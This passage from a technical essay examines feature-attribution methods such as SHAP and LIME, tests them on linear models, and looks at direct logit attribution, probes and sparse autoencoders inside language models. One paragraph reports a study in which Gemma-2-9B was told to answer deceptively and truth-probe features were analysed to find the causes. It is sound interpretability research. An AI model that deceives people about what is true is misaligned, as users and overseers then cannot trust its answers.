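For the original loan model, this gives the last row of the earlier table of baselines: 1.2 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.3 for years in the job. The starting value φ₀ must be the average prediction, −1.5, for the total to equal the woman's 0.3. Lundberg and Lee state the formula with the intercept as φ₀, which would be −2.0 here and make the total −0.2.

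The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. When they are not, the contributions depend on what it means for an input to be "known". Suppose a credit file contains two identical copies of the missed-payments column and the model uses only one. In the observational version of SHAP, learning the value of the unused copy reveals the other, so the two copies split the contribution equally. The interventional version, which is better for describing what a model computes, sets an input's value without using it to infer the others, so the unused copy gets zero. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the interventional version recovers the curves of any GAM without interactions, however strongly its inputs depend on each other.

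### Agreement with linear models as a requirement

Because it is clear what a linear model does, a new explanation method ought to give a sensible answer for one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use this requirement to check a method's design. In their framework, the score a method gives an input is a weighted sum of the model's outputs over many possible cases, and choosing a method means choosing the weights.

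They take a linear model with no intercept and inputs between 0 and 1. One choice of weights sets all the other inputs to zero, averages the output over the full range of the input in question and doubles it. The average of βx from 0 to 1 is β/2, so the result is the coefficient β. Another choice sets the other inputs to zero and uses the input's actual value, which gives the coefficient times the input. (If the model had an intercept, it would add twice the intercept to the first result and the intercept itself to the second.)

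The requirement helps catch bad methods, but it doesn't settle which one to use. The coefficient, the coefficient times the input, and SHAP's version with the average subtracted all describe a linear model correctly, but they answer different questions. Agreement on linear models also doesn't show how a method handles interactions. Consider the rule that gives the coefficient times the input in a linear model. Applied to the loan model with its interaction, and ignoring the intercept, it assigns 1.6 to missed payments and 1.2 to debt. It omits the further 1.6 that the interaction adds to the woman's linear predictor, because it never lets both inputs differ from zero at the same time.

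### Interactions that the sum hides

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent chance. They then explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that reveals the inputs in one chosen order:

| Input | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class |
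|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

LIME and SHAP give every input opposite signs, but this may be only because LIME's numbers are for dying instead of surviving. The two Break Down columns are better evidence that an input's contribution can change sign. Most second-class passengers were adults, so learning the boy's class before his age slightly lowers his predicted chance of survival. Once his age is known, learning that he was not in third class raises it by 48 percentage points. SHAP's 0.24 for class is an average over such orders, and that number alone does not show that the effect can be negative.

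Gosiewska and Biecek suggest showing the range of each contribution across different orders of the features. For the woman's loan, this would be 2.8 to 3.2 for missed payments and 0.3 to 0.7 for debt. In an additive model, each contribution would be the same in every order, so a wide range is a sign of interactions that the average hides.

Methods also differ in how they assign interactions to inputs. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compares explanations that describe a whole model with one curve per input. One approach averages the model's output over the other inputs, while another trains a GAM to imitate the model. SHAP splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. All of these are valid, and a model that isn't additive has no unique additive explanation. An interaction can even be missing from the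 curves. If a model contains the product x₁x₂, and both inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the product averages to zero for any value of x₁, so it doesn't affect the curve for x₁.

How much interactions matter depends on the data. On bicycle rentals, a neural network had a typical error of 0.38, and a GAM trained to imitate it had an error of 0.98. Adding terms for pairs of inputs lowered the GAM's error to 0.60. On the FICO credit data and the pneumonia data, the imitating GAM predicted outcomes as well as the network did, and adding pairs made no difference. SHAP's explanations of individual bicycle cases had an error of 0.37, but they add up to the network's output by design, so the low error doesn't show that they captured the interactions.

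### What a contribution says about small changes

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would happen if she changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that she cannot reliably learn this from SHAP. The result covers every method that treats each term of an additive model separately and whose contributions add up to the output minus the baseline. This includes Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

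Two invented models that use only the debt ratio show why. These are their outputs in log-odds of default:

| Debt ratio | Steady model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (baseline) | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 38% | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 40% (applicant) | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 42% | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Debt is the only input, so its contribution must be 1.0 in both models. If the applicant reduces her debt ratio to 38 percent, her risk falls in the steady model and rises in the peaked one. The contribution measures the difference from a distant baseline, but she wants to know how the model behaves near her own record. Interactions don't cause this problem, since both models are additive. Someone with a GAM could see the peak in its curve, but the explanation gives only the difference in height between two points.

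Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a statistical test in which she has to decide from the contributions whether the model's output is rising or falling near her record. For a class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for deciding can guarantee better results than random guessing. They also cite clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Such a value can also mean that the rule raises the estimate in some combinations and lowers it in others.

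This guarantee covers the worst case, and the attributions may be much more reliable for a particular trained model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception because the coefficient can be recovered from the contribution. The woman's five years in the job contribute 0.3 to her risk when the average is eight, yet more years would lower it, so a positive contribution does not mean that raising the input raises the output. Dividing 0.3 by the difference of −3 years gives the coefficient of −0.1, which is the exact answer to her question. In a neural network, the same division gives a number that may be wrong, even in sign.

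The lender can instead rerun the model with one fewer missed payment or a lower debt ratio and report the new result. This is the best way to answer a question about a specific change, and it works however opaque the model is. But it doesn't produce a short list of reasons, and the number of reruns grows quickly if the applicant wants to know about combinations of changes.

### Explanations with interaction terms

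Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, shows interactions that would otherwise be hidden. It measures the effect of each input alone and the extra effect of each pair. It then sorts these effects by size and works down the list, skipping any entry that contains an input it has already used. For the boy on the Titanic, it reports age and class as a single contribution.

The method would miss the interaction in the loan model. The entries are 2.8 for missed payments, 0.4 for the pair and 0.3 for debt. Missed payments come first, so the method skips the pair and assigns the remaining 0.7 to debt. A pair appears only if its extra effect is larger than the separate effect of each of its inputs.

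Gosiewska and Biecek tested how often interacting pairs of inputs appear by explaining 5,600 predictions from four models on each of 28 datasets. They report interactions in about 71 percent of explanations, but the counts in their tables come to about 36 percent overall and 51 percent for random forests. Even these figures are rough, because the method misses weaker interactions and also found interactions in 15 percent of the explanations of a model that had none. They attribute these false positives to correlated inputs, though the conversion to probabilities could be another cause.

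Bordt and von Luxburg offer a more exact reply. Their n-Shapley values assign a number to every group of up to n inputs. With n = 1, they are ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, they divide the woman's gap into the same three parts as before: 2.8 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.4 for the two together. Ordinary SHAP adds half of the 0.4 to each input. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values recover any additive model with interactions among up to n inputs.

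The recovered terms still depend on the baseline. With a baseline of zero missed payments and zero debt, the same model gives terms of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.6. A complete explanation can also be very long, with as many as 1,023 terms for a model with ten inputs. Researchers found that one random forest relied on interactions among many inputs at once.

Comparing ordinary SHAP values across enough cases can at least show that interactions exist. In an additive model, the same value of an input always gets the same contribution. But another applicant with two missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 percent would get 2.8 for her missed payments, while the woman gets 3.0. Bordt and von Luxburg plot the contributions of age in an income model and find them scattered around a curve. The scatter shrinks as they allow terms for larger groups of inputs, because the interactions then have their own terms.

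Longer explanations are also harder to use. Tan and colleagues gave 50 people with some training in machine learning different explanations of the bicycle network. Five of the 12 people who saw additive curves described the rush-hour peaks in demand, compared with none of the 12 who saw a decision tree with interactions. Four people with the curves and one with the tree found an error in the data. When the explanations covered only two inputs, however, everyone who saw a small tree could calculate the effect of a temperature change, but only one in seven could from curves. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a sum can be the more useful explanation for finding patterns, even when it leaves out interactions.

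## Linear models as test cases for explanation methods

A lender that runs SHAP on a neural network has no correct list of feature contributions to compare the result with. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on linear models, where anyone can calculate the contributions from the coefficients. They give each method only the model's outputs and check whether it recovers those contributions. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, call this a sanity check, since a method that gets a simple model wrong is unlikely to be right about a complex one.

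Other common tests have known weaknesses. In one, researchers train a network on artificial data in which only certain inputs matter, then check whether the explanation picks them out. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes data in which the labels depend only on inputs A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A network could predict accurately from C and D instead, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would then be marked wrong. Researchers can also remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes, but the altered cases may be unlike anything in the training data.

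### Forty datasets

Rahnama and colleagues trained linear regressions on 20 tabular datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on another 20. They explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one input's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 5,000 samples per case.

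They calculated the correct answer by multiplying each coefficient by the input's value. For the two classifiers, they worked in log-odds, where the terms add up, and gave the explanation methods log-odds instead of probabilities. Their version of naive Bayes also has one log-odds term per input, but each term follows a curve because it compares how well the value fits each class's bell curve.

The score for each case was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the inputs in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages:

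| Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected an accurate explanation method to average above 0.7 on a dataset, and certainly not below 0.5. LIME and SHAP exceeded 0.7 on every regression dataset, but with logistic regression they scored close to zero or below it on many datasets. LIME's scores for individual people in the Adult income data ranged from the best possible to the worst. The researchers conclude that nobody should currently trust these explanations for high-stakes classification.

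The gap in how well LIME and SHAP explain linear and logistic regression must come from the data, the settings or the scoring. Both methods received log-odds, and in log-odds a logistic regression is a weighted sum, just as a linear regression is. Methods that use only inputs and outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two. This rules out both explanations that Rahnama and colleagues suggest, which are that LIME and SHAP may perform worse on logistic regression because they fit a linear regression to probabilities, or because logistic regression has a more complex boundary between the classes.

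On the six classification datasets with only numerical inputs, the logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. Both methods average 0.01 on the 14 datasets that also have categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation.

### Three correct answers for one model

Researchers do not agree on what the correct answer for a linear model is. Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficients alone, and Rahnama and colleagues use the coefficient times the value. SHAP itself aims at a third answer, measured from the input's average. Take a yes-or-no input with a coefficient of 1 that is present in 70 percent of cases, so its mean is 0.7:

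| Input | Coefficient | Coefficient × value | Coefficient × (value − mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Absent | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

If the input is zero, a perfect SHAP explanation gives it −0.7, while the rule in the middle column gives it nothing. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, justifies the rule by saying that additive explanations do not cover inputs whose value is zero. This seems to confuse an input known to be zero with one whose value is unknown. SHAP gives nothing to an unknown input, but a known zero is still information, as when a lender knows that an applicant has no savings account.

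The preprint illustrates its rule with the logical function "and", which is true only if both inputs are 1. When the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the function is false because of the second input, but the rule gives all the credit to the first input and none to the second.

The coefficients alone are no better as a target for SHAP. Agarwal and colleagues scored several methods on logistic regressions, using up to 1,000 test cases per dataset. These are the rank correlations with the coefficients on home-equity loans and on the Adult data:

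| Method | Home-equity loans | Adult income |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of the model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Slope × value | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The slopes had to score 1.00 because they are the logistic regression's coefficients multiplied by a common factor. In the last row, the slope times the value ranks the inputs exactly as Rahnama and colleagues' correct answer does, so the perfect answer in one test scores 0.29 and 0.22 in the other. SHAP scores low mostly because it is not designed to report coefficients, though Agarwal and colleagues present results like these as showing the limitations of existing methods.

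Rahnama and colleagues object that coefficients are the same for every case, whereas a local explanation should depend on the case. The objection is fair if the explanation is meant to give each feature's contribution, but an applicant needs the coefficient to find out what a small change would do.

Their own rule has a different weakness, which is that it depends on where the scale starts. In the loan model, a debt ratio of 40 percent contributes 1.2 when measured from zero. If the lender first subtracts the average of 30 percent from everyone's ratio and adjusts the intercept to match, the contribution becomes 0.3, though every prediction stays the same. SHAP gives 0.3 both times. It is therefore no surprise that preprocessing changed the scores for logistic regression, even though it barely changed the models' accuracy:

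| Preprocessing | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised (average becomes 0) | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Min-max (lowest becomes 0, highest 1) | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.067 |
| Robust scaling | 0.192 | 0.298 | 0.176 |

LIME does best with standardised inputs and SHAP with the other two.

### How much of the failure is a mismatch

Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical inputs in their main experiment, so each has an average of zero. For these inputs, the coefficient times the value equals the coefficient times the distance from the average, and their answer agrees with SHAP's. But they turned each categorical input into a set of yes-or-no inputs, one per category, whose averages are not zero. If the data list ten occupations, nine of the ten inputs are zero for any one person. Multiplying the coefficient by the value gives all nine a contribution of zero,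 while SHAP gives each of them a different non-zero number.

The effect on a rank correlation can be large. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs:

| Input | Coefficient | Mean | This case | Coefficient × value | Exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | absent | 0 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | present | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | present | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Rahnama and colleagues used the absolute values of the numbers in the explanations. Ordered by absolute SHAP value, the inputs rank A, B, C, while the rule ranks them B, C, A. The rank correlation is −0.5, even though the SHAP explanation is correct. If we keep A's minus sign, the SHAP order becomes B, C, A and the correlation is 1.

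Such a mismatch would produce high scores on numerical data and scores near zero on data with categorical inputs, as reported. It probably explains much of the failure, but several results do not fit. SHAP scored only 0.22 on Spambase and 0.46 on Haberman, which have no categorical inputs. Min-max scaling moves the averages of numerical inputs away from zero, which should have lowered SHAP's score, but the score rose slightly. And when the researchers made an increasing number of 40 artificial inputs categorical, the scores of LIME and SHAP for logistic regression fell only a little.

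Permutation importance provides a check on the experiment itself. In a linear model, replacing an input's value with every value in the data changes the output on average by the coefficient times (mean − value). With standardised inputs, this is the correct answer used by Rahnama and colleagues with the sign reversed. If both lists use absolute values, permutation importance should score almost exactly 1 on linear regression. It averaged 0.677 and scored −0.105 on the Quakes dataset. By the formulas, it should rank a linear model's inputs just as SHAP does, so its lower average more likely comes from how they calculated or compared the numbers. Rahnama and colleagues instead take it as evidence that additive explanations have an advantage.

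The results for other similarity measures support the same conclusion. For linear regression, SHAP's average cosine similarity to the correct answer was 0.075, where 1 means the two lists are proportional. Lists that rank the inputs almost identically would normally have a high cosine similarity, so the comparison may have treated signs differently when measuring rank and cosine similarity. The Euclidean similarity scores for linear regression barely differed, with all three methods between 0.46 and 0.48.

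Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation and give an example where the correct answer is 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42. One explanation gives 0.21, 0.10 and 0.32, which keeps the correct order, and another gives 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12, which reverses it. They say that Euclidean and cosine similarity favour the second explanation, but the first is closer by both measures. They also acknowledge that if many inputs hardly matter, the order of those inputs is almost random, which lowers every method's rank correlation.

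Oddly, the scores of LIME and SHAP also dropped sharply on two datasets, Donor and Loan, when the sample size rose from 5,000 to 7,000. The researchers suggest that a larger sample may widen the neighbourhood, so that a local explanation becomes a global one. But local and global explanations of a linear model have the same coefficients, so a wider neighbourhood should not matter for logistic regression.

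The study is therefore weak evidence that LIME and SHAP cannot explain logistic regression. It better supports the conclusion that the test's result depends on details most users never see. A fair replication would calculate the correct answer from the same baseline as each method, keep the signs and report the size of the errors.

### Matching the answer to the method

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, took most of these precautions. They argue that raw coefficients are the wrong target for both methods, because LIME returns coefficients for rescaled data and SHAP returns contributions measured from an average. They undid LIME's rescaling and multiplied its coefficients by the input values, and they corrected SHAP's numbers for its baseline. They then explained GAMs and neural networks built as sums of smaller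 networks, so the true size of each term was known. The errors below are cosine distances, where 0 is perfect:

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
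| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

With the baseline corrected, SHAP is almost exact on the tabular data. It can therefore very likely explain a logistic regression in log-odds, which is simpler than any of these models.

LIME's large errors may come partly from another mismatch. LIME fits a straight line near the case, and multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives the right contribution only if the whole term is a straight line through zero. For the term x², the contribution at x = 3 is 9, but the slope there is 6, so multiplying slope by value gives 18. A user who reads LIME's number as a slope would avoid this error.

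Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs, did worse than ordinary SHAP. Its error on the Boston GAM was 0.111. But a method that accounts for correlations can credit an input the model never uses, as with the duplicate column of missed payments, and that counts as an error here because the correct answer is what the model computes.

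They also tested the methods on 2,000 artificial formulas, such as

x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

in which some terms contain interactions. Errors grew for all the methods as the formulas gained more inputs, more interactions and interactions among more inputs at once. SHAP remained the most accurate. LIME failed to produce any explanation for a substantial share of the formulas, mostly complicated ones, which makes its average look better than it should.

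An additive explanation has no separate number for an interaction, so Carmichael and Scheirer add up its numbers for the interacting inputs and compare the sum with the true total for that group. In the loan model with an interaction, SHAP assigns 3.0 to missed payments and 0.5 to debt, which add up to the correct total of 3.5. An explanation that assigned all 3.5 to debt would also match, so the comparison does not test how SHAP divides an interaction between inputs. In theory, SHAP's totals for such groups are always exact if it treats the inputs as independent, so its growing errors on the formulas probably come from estimating the values with a limited sample.

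In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, a smaller comparison, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression to predict from the text of an admission note whether a patient would die in hospital. For one note, they listed the words with the largest effects in the model and according to SHAP and LIME. SHAP's list matched the model's except for one word in each. LIME's list shared only two words with the model's, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive").

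Text suits SHAP in this test because most words are absent from most notes. A word's average value is therefore close to zero, so measuring from the average is nearly the same as measuring from zero. The only item in the model's list missing from SHAP's list was a marker that replaces every number in the text. Numbers are common in hospital notes, so the marker's average is probably well above zero and its contribution relative to that average is probably small. We would expect this exception from the difference in baselines, though one note is very little evidence about either method.

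### Scores that need no correct answer

For opaque models, researchers often use scores that need no known answer. Linear models can test these scores too, because a good score should rate the true explanation highest. Naylor and colleagues calculated infidelity for 100 notes, where lower is better:

| Model | True explanation | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.00192 | 0.00184 | 0.00195 |
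| EBM | 0.00359 | 0.00333 | 0.00348 |

SHAP scored better on infidelity than the true explanations for both models, and LIME did so for the EBM. Naylor and colleagues call this counterintuitive. It probably happened because infidelity treats an explanation's numbers as slopes, while the true explanations list each word's contribution to the prediction for one note. The true explanations also did worst on a stability measure, which penalises explanations that change a lot when the text changes a little.

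Deletion is another popular score. It replaces inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. A low total counts as good because it means the output fell quickly. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the result depends on what replaces the inputs, even for linear models. If zeros replace the inputs, the best possible ranking is by coefficient times value. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each input, they find that the best ranking is by coefficient alone.

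The reason is easy to see with two inputs. Let the first have a coefficient of 2 and a value of 1, and the second a coefficient of 1 and a value of 3. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 2 and setting the second to zero changes it by 3, so the second looks more important. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so it changes the output by 1 through the first input and by 0.5 through the second. Now the first looks more important, and the values 1 and 3 no longer matter. (The proof has the direction wrong for noise. Noise that is positive on average raises the output when a coefficient is positive, so the lowest total comes from starting with the smallest coefficient. The best order still depends only on the coefficients.)

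Each of the two disputed rules for the correct answer is thus optimal for a different version of the same test. One of Agarwal and colleagues' scores measures how far the predicted probability moves when a little random noise is added to the inputs an explanation ranks highest. On the home-equity data, the slopes and LIME scored 0.076, while SHAP scored 0.045 and the slope times the value 0.046, not far above the 0.039 of a random ranking. Because a test based on noise favours coefficients from the start, these scores do not independently confirm that SHAP is less faithful.

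Picard and colleagues found the same instability in image networks, where the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods changed with the values used to replace removed pixels. A related score, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80 percent of the score came from images unlike anything the network had trained on. They propose a replacement image meant to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It removes more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to normal images, but it must be made separately for each network.

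### What a pass is worth

An explanation method that passes a test on linear models may still fail on opaque ones. The test can catch programming errors, too few samples or a badly chosen baseline, but it cannot check how the method divides an interaction's effect among the inputs, because a linear model has no interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that typical neural networks contain more interactions, among more inputs, than even their artificial formulas.

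An explanation method can pass a test on linear models and still explain little about an opaque model. Slopes, for example, get a perfect score in Agarwal and colleagues' test on every logistic regression, but in a neural network a slope describes only very small changes around one case.

One way round this limit is to take the correct answer from the opaque model itself. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do this with artificial data. For tables, each input can take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The correct importance of an input is the change in the model's output when that input drops by one step. The altered case is still an ordinary one for the model, so the answer does not depend on how the model treats strange inputs. They trained a network to answer yes when

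0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and made similar tests for images and time series, in which they removed parts of a drawn bird, such as its wings. They report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

This approach works for any model, but it does not settle the dispute. On a linear model, lowering an input by one step changes the output by the coefficient times the step, so the correct answers would be proportional to the coefficients, as in Agarwal and colleagues' test. SHAP would again lose points because it measures something different. The formula for the table data is also a sum of one curve per input, so its only interactions come from the cut-off at 0.6.

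When a model has real interactions, changing one input at a time is one choice about how to count them. In the loan model with an interaction, this method gives 3.2 for missed payments and 0.7 for debt, which counts the interaction twice. SHAP's values of 3.0 and 0.5 would be errors in a test based on this method, but 3.2 and 0.7 would be the errors if the test required the contributions to add up.

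## Sums of contributions inside neural networks

LIME and SHAP fit a sum to an opaque model from the outside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal calculations, look instead for sums that the network already computes. Large language models compute several such sums, and their last step is very similar to a logistic regression.

### The last step of a language model

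A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of that list. Each token i has its own weights, wᵢ. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · h

pᵢ = e^(scoreᵢ) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

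With only two possible tokens, the probability of one is the logistic function of its score minus the other's score. With more tokens, the difference between two tokens' scores is still the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

For example, a tiny invented model might have a final list of two numbers, (2, 1). If the weights for "Paris" are 1.5 and 0.5, its score is 3.5. If the weights for "Rome" are 0.5 and 1, its score is 2. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives "Paris" e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the probability of "Rome". In a real model the list has hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody has named them. The last step is as simple as the loan model, but its inputs fail Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires each input to have an intuitive meaning.

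### Dividing a score among layers

The final list is also a sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A language model starts with a list of numbers for the current token, called its embedding. Each layer calculates another list and adds it to the running total, called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The other layers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are small networks like the one on Slack and colleagues' worksheet.

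Because a token's score is a weighted sum of the total, it divides exactly among the embedding and the layers. This is direct logit attribution, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula:

score = w · (embedding) + sum of w · (each attention output) + sum of w · (each MLP output)

In the tiny model, suppose the embedding is (0.5, 0.5), the first layer adds (1, −0.5) and the second adds (0.5, 1). Subtracting the weights for "Rome" from those for "Paris" gives (1, −0.5). The embedding therefore contributes 0.25 to the difference of 1.5 between the two scores, the first layer 1.25 and the second layer nothing.

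An attention layer's output can be divided further. It is the sum of the outputs of several parts, called heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this division to measure how much each group of words in a prompt directly contributes to the answer.

These contributions leave out indirect effects. A layer that only prepares information for a later layer has a small contribution, even if the answer depends on it. Large contributions can also cancel out. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer contributes only 0.7 to a difference between scores. Its features related to verifying and checking contribute 3.5, but its other features offset most of that.

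### Normalisation

Most language models rescale the final list before calculating the scores. A common method divides every entry by the root mean square of the list, which is √((2² + 1²) / 2) = 1.58 in the tiny model. The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" then shrinks from 1.5 to 0.95. Every layer affects the divisor, so the layers now interact.

Researchers usually deal with this by treating the divisor as a constant. The contributions then still add up, but they may not match what happens when someone removes a part and recalculates the divisor:

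| Part | Contribution with the divisor fixed | Actual effect of the part |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| First layer | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Second layer | 0 | −0.47 |

The second layer seems to contribute nothing, but removing it would raise the difference from 0.95 to 1.41, because the remaining list is shorter and so has a smaller divisor. The embedding's contribution even has the wrong sign. Conversely, *READ* (2026), a study of a video model, points out that an input that only stretches the list gets credit, although the division cancels the stretch.

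In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error of direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On average, the error was 49 percent of the typical size of the true effect. They then replaced the normalisation divisors with constants one at a time, retraining the model briefly after each change, and the error fell to zero. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, but the new models predicted slightly less well and were overconfident. It is therefore possible to split a language model's output exactly among its components, but state-of-the-art models still use normalisation.

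### Probes

Researchers also use logistic regression to find out what information a network contains. To test whether a layer represents the truth of a statement, they run the model on many true and false statements and record the residual stream at that layer. They then fit a logistic regression, called a linear probe, that predicts "true" or "false" from the recorded numbers.

If the probe works on new statements, a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer. But a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for this, in which researchers give each word a random label and measure how well a probe learns those labels.

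A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, and the probe's weights are fitted to the researcher's labels rather than taken from the model. Those weights can also include suppressors, like the weight on the electrode that picked up only a heartbeat. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing or removing it and seeing whether the model's answers change. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of test on four models. Probes recovered a concept's category from all four, but in one, Qwen3 14B, changing that information often had little effect on the predicted words.

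### Rewriting activations as features

A probe's inputs are still unnamed numbers. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have entries. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by rewriting the list as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list of numbers, each d is another fixed list that represents one feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. There may be tens of thousands of features, but for any one token most of the z values are zero. Training minimises the error in reconstructing h plus a penalty on active features. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

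Applying a probe with weights w to this sum gives a weighted sum over features, in which w · dᵢ is the coefficient of feature i and zᵢ is its value. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a truth probe this way. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked 16,384 features by the size of their coefficients in the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

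Removing features that ranked highly in both lists reversed the model's answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on the number of features removed. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe reversed the answer for 6 percent, and removing random features did so for 1 percent. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with 12 and 9 percent of answers reversed. Part of the gap also results from the selection method, because the researchers chose the first group for its influence on the answer.

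Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. The 16 features with the largest coefficients reversed 6.1 percent of answers, while 16 features chosen for their contributions to the probe's output reversed 17.6 percent. A large coefficient has no effect when the feature's value is zero, just as a large coefficient for missed payments doesn't affect an applicant who has missed none.

### SHAP on autoencoder features

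Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify the features that matter in a language model. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small and used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7. They then trained two classifiers to predict from the features whether a review was positive. A logistic regression was 76 percent accurate, and a small neural network with 32 hidden units, which used 116 of the features, was 74 percent accurate.

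SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and multiplying the slope by the distance from the average give exactly the same numbers for the logistic regression. For the neural classifier, their results differ, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80.

For the causal test, the researchers increased each of the 116 features in turn inside GPT-2 and measured how much the difference between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. They compared these changes with each method's average scores over many sentences. The table shows rank correlations, first ignoring signs and then including them. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

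| Classifier | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | SHAP and the two identical methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic | Coefficient | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural | Slope × distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they find the features the model uses. The data support this, but the result for direction is weak evidence about SHAP. In a logistic regression, a feature's average SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is mostly chance. The coefficient is also the better guide to direction in principle, because the test measures what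 happens when a feature increases.

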